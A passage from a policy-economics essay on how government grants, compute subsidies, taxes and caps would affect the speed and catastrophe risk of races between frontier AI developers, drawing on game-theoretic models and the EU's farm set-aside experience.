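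The effect of larger budgets on risk depends on whether firms want AGI to arrive. With two firms, each expects to gain from its arrival, so impatience gives them a reason to hurry. Large budgets make the wait short anyway, which weakens that reason, and the firms shift money to safety. With six firms, each expects to lose from AGI's arrival and holds back to delay a likely disaster. When budgets are large, AGI will arrive soon whatever one firm does, so each has less to gain from holding back. With three firms, arrival is worth nothing on average, so its timing does not matter and the size of the budget has no effect on risk. If one of the six firms with large budgets gave up, the risk would fall only from 29.1% to 28.2%, and that firm would lose its chance of the prize.

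In this illustration, the effect of extra money on risk changes sign at exactly three firms because the risk depends on the share of the budget that goes to speed. If the risk depended on the total amount spent on safety, a larger budget would buy more safety, and extra money would still reduce the risk with somewhat more than three firms.

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms can spend their resources only on speed or safety, so a fixed grant that adds to those resources goes entirely into the race. This result applies only to a developer that cannot raise enough money elsewhere.

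### Cheaper compute for one developer or for all

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, make the opposite assumption. Their developers can buy as much compute as they like at a given price and divide it between performance and safety:

performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

safety = A × (compute for safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

A and B measure how productive the compute is, and α and β measure how quickly the results grow with more of it. θ measures how much harder a system becomes to keep safe as its performance improves. Safety is the odds that a developer does not cause a disaster, so 9 means 9 to 1, or a 90% chance. Each developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, as in the contest for 100.

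If all developers are identical, cheaper compute makes a disaster less likely only when θ is smaller than α/β. Doubling both kinds of compute multiplies safety by 2^(α − θβ). With α, β and θ all at 0.5, a developer that starts with a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster rises to 91.5%. With θ at 1.5, it falls to 88.3%, because the gain in performance adds more risk than the extra safety work removes.

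A subsidy to one developer can work differently. If it is large enough, competitors can no longer keep up, and the subsidised developer can afford to spend heavily on safety, so the risk of disaster approaches zero. A modest subsidy to the same company can increase the risk, because the race is still close. Choosing the recipient is also difficult:

- Suppose one developer gets more performance from the same compute. When θ is fairly high, subsidising that developer is safer than subsidising its weaker rival, because a wider lead relieves the pressure to cut corners. At still higher values, subsidising nobody is safest. When θ is low and every developer can cause a disaster, helping the weaker one is better.
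- Suppose one developer thinks that safety is harder to achieve than its rival does. Subsidising the more cautious company is safer if their beliefs differ enough and only the winner can cause a disaster. If the difference is small, the subsidy can backfire.
- Suppose instead that one developer fears a disaster more. In many cases it is safer to subsidise the less worried company, because a subsidy to the cautious one leads its rival to take more risks to keep up.

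*Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors*, a blog post on an earlier version of the model, suggests a reason for the last result. In this model, a company that falls behind never gives up, and it can cause a disaster even if it loses. If only the strongest performer could cause a disaster, a company that could not win would stop competing, and a subsidy to its cautious rival would look better.

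Several of these results depend on the chosen functional forms. The threshold α/β follows from the power laws. Jensen and colleagues cite experiments showing that performance grows with compute as a power law, but they note there is much less research on safety. The benefit of a very large subsidy to one company depends on the prize having a fixed size. If better performance is valuable in itself, even without rivals, the result no longer strictly holds. Jensen and colleagues also checked their claims numerically at a finite set of parameter values, without general proofs, and their model does not allow firms to enter or leave the race.

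A discount on compute is a coupled subsidy, so none of these results describes a decoupled grant. In this model, a fixed grant would change nothing, because no developer is short of cash, and the recipient would spend none of it on the race. In the other model, the recipient spends all of it on the race. Which answer is closer to reality depends on whether the recipient is short of cash.

### Developers that can already pay for the race

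Judging by the contest, the best-financed developers would hardly change their spending if they received a grant. They might still react to a grant that helped a weaker rival, as the first firm did when it raised its spending from 21.6 to 25. That reaction would be small if the rival remained far behind, since increasing the rival's funds from 10 to 10.1 raises the leader's spending by only about 0.06.

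*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how extra compute would shorten the time between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, progress depends on the square root of research compute, and three racing labs take 18 months to cover this period. By Gan's formula, 10% more research compute would shorten it to about 17.5 months. The 0.25% increase in the earlier example of a $5 billion grant would save less than half a day. Gan takes the 18 months from a scenario rather than from data, and assumes the square-root relationship.

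A grant that leaves the labs' rivalry unchanged does not slow the race. In the same model, a common limit on every lab's research would lengthen the 18 months to 69 and greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe. The labs race because each gains from arriving early but bears only part of the danger it adds. Gan sets the strength of the rivalry so that racing labs devote half of their compute to research. The model therefore estimates how much rivalry would explain that speed, but it is not independent evidence that labs will choose it.

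A fixed grant could even make a well-financed developer more careful. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster ends all profits, and a firm that expects its rival to stand still takes the next step if the percentage gain in profits exceeds the added risk of disaster. Suppose a firm earns $10 billion a year and another step would add $1 billion, a gain of 10%, with an 8% risk of disaster. The firm goes ahead. If it also receives $5 billion a year for as long as it survives, the same step raises its income by only 6.7%, which is less than the 8% risk, so it is better off stopping.

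This effect would be slight for a company the size of Anthropic. Ten years of $5 billion payments are worth about 2.6% of its value, which would reduce a 10% gain to roughly 9.7%. The effect would matter more for a smaller company, unless it was short of cash and used the grant to speed up.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses two firms whose capabilities may exceed a safety threshold that rises at a steady rate. When the firms are equally capable, both pause if they are only a little above the threshold, but race if they are far above it. If both were near the point where they switch from pausing to racing, even a little extra money could push them past it. The effect could last, because a firm racing at full speed gains capability faster than the threshold rises.

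### Grants that draw in new entrants

When N firms with enough money compete for the prize of 100, each spends 100(N − 1)/N². Adding a third firm reduces each firm's spending from 25 to 22.2, but raises total spending from 50 to 66.7 and cuts each firm's profit from 25 to 11.1. Adding a fourth raises total spending to 75.

Suppose a company must spend 15 on a data centre before it can compete. With two firms already in the race, it would earn 11.1 by competing, so it stays out. A grant of 5 that it receives only if it joins would bring it in. The same grant paid unconditionally would not, because the company could keep the money and stay out. A closed list of recipients therefore prevents the grants from drawing in new companies, as long as companies expect the list to stay closed.

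A closed list can still keep a company in the race. An eligible developer that has built its data centre but run out of cash would earn 11.1 by continuing, and the grant pays for it to do so. Total spending is then 66.7 instead of falling to 50. Farm payments similarly keep some land in production, but other farmers do not farm harder as a result.

Economists disagree about whether more competitors make a race more dangerous. More competitors do increase the danger in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. In Gan's model, each lab races harder as the number of labs rises, provided that the industry's total danger at a given research share stays the same. If each new lab adds its own danger, the labs may slow down, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

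*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) had earlier reached the opposite conclusion. In its model, each player chooses how tightly to restrict a technology, and looser restrictions make a player more competitive at no cost. The chance of catastrophe depends only on the least careful player. Two players are the worst case, because each additional player makes it less likely that one player's extra risk will decide who wins.

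That result depends on how much the players value winning. In Polborn's formula, if winning is a tenth as good as a catastrophe is bad, the pressure to loosen restrictions is about 10% lower with three players than with two. If winning is twice as good as a catastrophe is bad, the pressure is about 7% higher with three. A government that funds a new developer therefore cannot assume that doing so will lower the pressure, or that it will raise it.

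UChicago Harris reports that a new public project designed to put safety before speed could encourage private firms to be more cautious. Such a project would need conditions on how it spends its money, so it could not receive a fully decoupled grant.

Competition can also slow companies down. Choi and colleagues found that firms may wait for a rival to release a new system first and learn from what goes wrong. If a grant helped one developer release its system early, others might hold back theirs. But the Choi model concerns the release of finished systems, so we can infer little from it about how much compute companies use in training.

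### Rivals abroad

Governments may want to help domestic developers because foreign ones are also racing. Suppose two countries each have one developer with only 10 to spend, and each government can give its developer a fixed grant of 15.

| Who pays a grant | Home developer spends | Foreign developer spends | Total | Home developer's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither government | 10 | 10 | 20 | 50% |
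| Home government only | 21.6 | 10 | 31.6 | 68% |
| Both governments | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50% |

If the home government pays, its developer's chance of winning rises from 50% to 68% when the other government does not pay, and from 32% to 50% when it does. The other government faces the same choice. If both pay, the race uses two and a half times as much money and each developer's chance is still 50%. A government that cares enough about winning therefore has an incentive to pay whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither paid.

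*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even a larger danger would not stop such a race. If a catastrophe would strike every player, the loss appears in all their payoffs and cancels out when they decide how soon to deploy the technology. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, each firm prefers to stop when the danger is high enough, as long as its rival stops too, and each can see whether the other has stopped. The chance of mutual restraint therefore depends partly on whether governments can observe what developers abroad are doing.

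*Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the view that racing is the best choice whatever an opponent does. It argues that supporters of racing may overestimate the gains, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. In the table, a foreign government that would otherwise have paid nothing might start paying after the home government does, and the home developer's gain of 18 percentage points would then last only until the foreign grant arrived.

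The foreign-rivals argument also conflicts with the purpose of a decoupled grant, which is meant to leave the developer's scaling unchanged. If both developers already have enough money, fixed payments don't change either one's spending or chance of winning, so they don't help one country stay ahead. If the home developer is short of money, a payment improves its chances only by letting it spend more on the race.

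## Could a grant be made neutral, or made to hold scaling back?

A government that supports AI developers may want them to scale as they would without the money, or to scale less. A fixed grant makes some companies slightly more cautious, but otherwise it can at best achieve the first aim, because nothing in its terms rewards restraint. To reduce scaling, a government has to pay for restraint, limit compute or tax it.

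### Terms that keep a grant neutral

Five terms would remove most of the incentives that a fixed grant could still create.

| Term | Incentive it removes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Closed reference period | Using more compute now to earn a larger grant later | Newer companies receive nothing |
| Fixed final payment | Building a record in case the government renews the scheme | Support ends even if the reason for it remains |
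| No duty to train models | Training only to stay eligible | The public gets nothing in return |
| Payment continues if the company closes | Keeping a loss-making company open | The government pays people who no longer work on AI |
| No borrowing against the grant | Turning years of payments into compute today | The rule is hard to enforce |

A final date works only if companies believe it. In the earlier example, each dollar spent on compute earned an expected 7.5 cents in future grants. If a final date in the law reduced the chance of renewal from 60% to 20%, that expected amount would fall to 2.5 cents. But a later government could extend the scheme, or cut it early, as happened with England's delinked payments.

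A single payment at the start would leave nothing to cancel and no yearly scheme to extend, but it would give a company that is short of cash more to spend at once. At 5% interest, $300 million a year for ten years is worth about $2.3 billion today. A bank might lend a similar sum against the yearly payments, which is the reason for a ban on such borrowing.

Such a ban would be easy to evade. Even if a loan contract never mentions the grant, a bank will lend more to a company with a guaranteed $300 million a year. The ban also would not affect the yearly payments, which a cash-limited company would spend on compute. The government could avoid this by paying the people who owned the company on some past date. They might reinvest the money in the company, but they could equally invest it elsewhere.

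The scheme would also need a rule for takeovers. If the grant lapsed when one developer bought another, the smaller company would have a reason to stay independent. If the buyer inherited the payments, the grant would raise the sale price without discouraging the sale.

### What would the money be for?

A company that receives a grant on these terms owes the public nothing in return, so the government cannot use the grant to buy research, access or safety. The main remaining purpose is compensation, for example when a government replaces a research credit for data centres with a fixed sum, much as the EU replaced its coupled payments. Compensated companies would have less reason to lobby against the change. Past records suit this purpose because they roughly measure what each company is losing and nobody can alter them.

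One objection is that most of the money would go to the companies that need it least. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, argues that preferential tax policies already fund part of the AI boom, which contributes little to public revenue. Paying for past compute could also set a precedent. Even if the reference period never moves, companies may come to expect governments to reward the winners of a technology race, and scale faster in the hope of another scheme.

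These objections are much weaker when the grant replaces a subsidy of similar value, because shareholders then gain little overall. A perfectly neutral grant that replaces no subsidy is a gift to shareholders.

### Conditions and earmarked money

Most governments would want something in return for a grant. But a condition is useful only if it changes what the company does, and the payment then depends on the company's current behaviour.

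Earmarking the grant for safety research would not necessarily avoid this problem, because the company could use the grant to replace its own safety spending. Suppose it already plans to spend $200 million of its own money on safety, and the government gives it $150 million that it may spend only on safety. The company can charge $150 million of the planned work to the grant and spend its own $150 million on something else. Its accounts would correctly show that the whole grant went to safety, although safety spending had not risen. A $300 million grant would force it to spend at least $100 million more on safety than it had planned, but would still free the $200 million of its own money. Whether the freed money goes to scaling depends on whether the company is short of cash, as with an unrestricted grant.

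The government could require the company to keep spending $200 million of its own money on safety. It would then need a record of past spending, and a company that expected the rule would have a reason to spend less beforehand, the reverse of the incentive that rebasing creates.

Auditors would also have to decide what counts as safety research. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, predicts in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that regulators would find this very difficult, because companies know more than regulators do and most research will probably mix safety with capability. A method for checking a model's reasoning, for instance, might also help train a better model.

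The group would solve this by making companies publish the code and results. A company that did capability work under the safety label would then pay the full cost and share the benefit with all its competitors. But if companies had to disclose too much, they would keep their most advanced code out of safety experiments, and the research would be less relevant to their real systems. The group therefore suggests starting with about 5% of compute, letting companies withhold details such as a model's architecture, and raising the percentage once the arrangement works.

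A government could also pay companies for the level of safety they reach instead of for what they spend on safety. *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, a summary of later work on the race model of Jensen and colleagues, reports that subsidies companies can use only for safety research promote safety better than compute discounts they can use as they like. Subsidies for companies whose plans meet a certified level of safety can work much better still, and so can penalties for companies that fall short. The certificate covers the level of safety a company will reach after it receives the money, so a careful company cannot qualify on its reputation and then become careless. Such a subsidy is coupled to safety instead of compute.

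### When the EU paid farmers to produce less

Set-aside, the EU's policy of paying farmers to leave land idle, began as a voluntary scheme in 1988. The 1992 reform at first required larger farms to idle 15% of their land if they changed which fields were idle each year, or 20% if they kept the same fields idle. The payment for 1996/97 was 68.83 ecus per tonne of the region's past average yield, so a farmer in a region that averaged five tonnes per hectare received about 344 ecus per idle hectare.

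Farmers set aside 8 million hectares in 1994 and 7.5 million in 1995, according to the European Commission's *Working Notes on the Common Agricultural Policy* (1997). Some of this land was still farmed, because the rules allowed crops for non-food uses. Farmers grew such crops on about 1 million hectares in 1995/96. Most were oilseeds, and many of those became biofuel.

Economists call it slippage when output falls by less than the land in production:

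slippage = 1 − (percentage fall in output ÷ percentage fall in land).

If farmers idle 15% of their land and output falls by 12%, slippage is 20%. The Commission's statistics for the 12 member countries at the time give a rough idea of what happened to cereals.

| Change since 1992 | Land under cereals | Cereal output | Slippage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | −8.4% | −1.4% | 84% |
| 1994 | −9.7% | −4.1% | 58% |
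| 1994, without Spain | −9.1% | −5.0% | 45% |

Weather accounts for part of the gap. In 1993, Spanish farmers sowed 13% less land than in 1992 but harvested 22% more grain, because the yield per hectare rose by 40%. The EU's 1992 harvest was also well below the 181 million tonnes of 1991, and the harvest fell by about 11% between 1991 and 1994. The cuts in guaranteed prices also gave farmers a separate reason to produce less. The figures therefore can't show exactly how much slippage set-aside caused.

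Rygnestad and Fraser (1995, *An analysis of the effectiveness of the set-aside policy*) used a model of a wheat farm with good, average and poor land to isolate one cause of slippage. Slippage was at most 11% when the farmer had to rotate the idle land. It reached 51% when the farmer could idle the same fields permanently, on a farm where exactly a fifth of the land was poor and the farmer idled all the poor land.

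Farmers idled their worst fields because the payment was the same for any field, as Fraser (2001) explains in *Using Principal-Agent Theory to Deal with Output Slippage*. In Fraser's example, a farm has three equal areas that yield about 10, 8 and 5 tonnes per hectare, so idling the worst one reduces output by only 22%. Fraser proposed paying more for idling better land, but farmers could then idle a poor field and claim it was a good one. Inspectors would have to check the quality of idle land as well as its area. In the example, cheating was more profitable on average even with a 50% chance of inspection and the loss of the whole payment if caught. Only farmers who disliked risk enough would stay honest.

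Farmers can also work the remaining land harder. *Unintended consequences of environmental policies* (Chakir and Thomas, 2020) studied farms in the Meuse area of eastern France from 2006 to 2010. It found that a set-aside subsidy can encourage farmers to use fertiliser and pesticide more intensively, and that a tax on those inputs could offset the effect.

The EU ended set-aside because the surpluses had ended. It had lowered the compulsory rate to 10% for the 1996 harvest and 5% for the 1997 harvest as stocks fell, then fixed it at 10% from 1999/2000. By 2007 grain prices were at historic highs, and public stocks had fallen from 14 million tonnes to 2.5 million in a single marketing year, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Regulation derogating from Regulation (EC) No 1782/2003* (2007). Ministers unanimously cut the rate to zero for the 2008 harvest, according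 to a European Parliament summary. In November 2008 they agreed to abolish set-aside for arable land (European Commission, 2008).

Before the suspension, the Commission estimated that farmers would bring only 1.6 to 2.9 million of the 3.8 million hectares then under compulsory set-aside back into use. If that was right, the EU had been paying farmers to idle between 0.9 and 2.2 million hectares that they would have left idle anyway, at least in the short term.

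### Paying AI developers to use less compute

Payments for idle chips would have the same weaknesses. Suppose a developer has 100,000 new chips and 50,000 old ones that are each a third as powerful. If the government pays the developer to switch off a third of its chips, it will switch off the old ones and lose only 14% of its computing power. Basing the payment on the computing power switched off would fix this, but inspectors would then have to check what each chip can do. A developer could also switch off its own chips and rent others.

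The baseline would be harder to set for AI developers than for farms, because the area of farmland hardly changes from year to year. If a developer used 100 units of compute last year and plans to use 200 this year, paying it for each unit it stays below 100 gives it little reason to hold back. Paying it for each unit it stays below 200 would require the government to know the developer's plans, which the developer has a reason to exaggerate.

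Payments for restraint also cost the government more than a limit or a tax. To reduce the output of the producer in the worked example, the government could pay it 2 for every unit below 100 that it does not make, or tax it 2 on every unit it does make. In both cases, the producer stops when the next unit earns 12, at about 69 units. The government could also forbid it to make more than that.

| | Units produced | Effect on the government's budget | Producer's profit |
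|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 100 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Payment of 2 for each unit not made | 69 | −61 | 1,033 |
| Legal limit | 69 | 0 | 972 |
| Tax of 2 on each unit made | 69 | +139 | 833 |

### Direct limits

The AI Futures Project published its proposals in August 2026, after more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to help develop ways to pace automated AI development. Its main proposal for compute would require each frontier company to use at least 70% of its compute to run models for outside customers and at least 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for improving capabilities. The AI Futures Project would test smaller minimums now and apply the full ones once AI can automate all of software engineering.

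Auditors with wide access to the companies would check how they use compute. A company could still cheat by paying an outside firm to generate training data and counting that compute as customer use, or by training on its customers' conversations. The proposal would ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on data they retain from serving customers.

A minimum percentage does not limit the amount of compute spent on capabilities, because a company that doubles its compute also doubles the 5% it may spend on them. The group therefore proposes that the government measure the companies' models and adjust the percentages if capabilities grow too fast. It also concedes that a constant percentage gains most of its extra time early on, while a slowdown would be more valuable later, when the systems are more dangerous.

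In November, two of its researchers proposed a simpler version in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026). Auditors would verify each company's account of how it uses its compute, and the share for capability research would then be capped. In their example, the share falls from 66% to 20%. They think that auditors with additional powers could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to mislead them. They also roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

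Limits on compute would also have slippage, because companies would drop their least useful experiments first. If progress depends on the square root of research compute, as Gan assumed, cutting research's share of compute from 66% to 20% removes 70% of research compute but slows progress by 45%.

A bill introduced in California on 8 December 2026 would put a cap of this kind into law. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors, explain in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) that it would limit the share of compute that very large developers use for frontier research from April 2027. After finishing a new model, these developers would also have to wait a set period before using it to automate that research. The bill covers companies that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past 12 months and have trained at least one model with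 more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A company can escape the limits by spending less, so this threshold discourages scaling, unlike a grant's threshold.

A national limit does not bind developers abroad. The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese companies would take about a year to catch up if American ones stopped. That lead would give the United States time for a temporary slowdown, but a longer one would need an international agreement.

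### Taxes on compute

Ramzanali lists 34 possible taxes on AI, including taxes on cloud computing, computer equipment and tokens (the small units of text that models process). Another option is to make data centres ineligible for existing federal tax breaks, which would raise the cost of scaling without a new tax.

These taxes would affect scaling differently. A tax on chips raises the cost of both training and serving customers. A tax on tokens sold to users, which the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood proposed in 2025, leaves training untaxed, and a developer with a fixed amount of compute might respond by using more of it for training. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) mentions a more direct option, a tax on the number of computing operations each company uses. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, warn that AI taxes may be hard to measure, drive activity elsewhere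 and slow innovation, and that governments should match each tax to a specific harm. To slow scaling without discouraging the use of AI, a government would have to tax only the compute used for capability research. Auditors would then have to distinguish that compute from the rest, as they would under a direct limit.

It is also hard to predict how much a tax would reduce scaling. Suppose a government wants to cut research compute by 70%. If compute responds to cost as strongly as the number of units does in the worked example, a tax of 83% is enough. If compute fell by only 1% for each 1% rise in cost, the tax would have to be 233%. A limit on compute fixes the quantity directly but raises no money.

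A fixed grant could be useful alongside a tax. If the government returned the 139 it collects from the producer as a fixed sum, the producer would still make 69 units, because each unit would still cost 12. Its profit would be 972, the same as under a limit. The refund must not depend on how much tax the producer pays, or it would cancel the tax. To restore the original profit of 1,000, the government would have to pay 167, which is 28 more than the tax raises.

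Developers in a race may need no compensation if the policy binds every rival. In the contest for a prize of 100, limiting each firm's spending to 15 leaves both with an even chance of winning and raises each firm's expected profit from 25 to 35.
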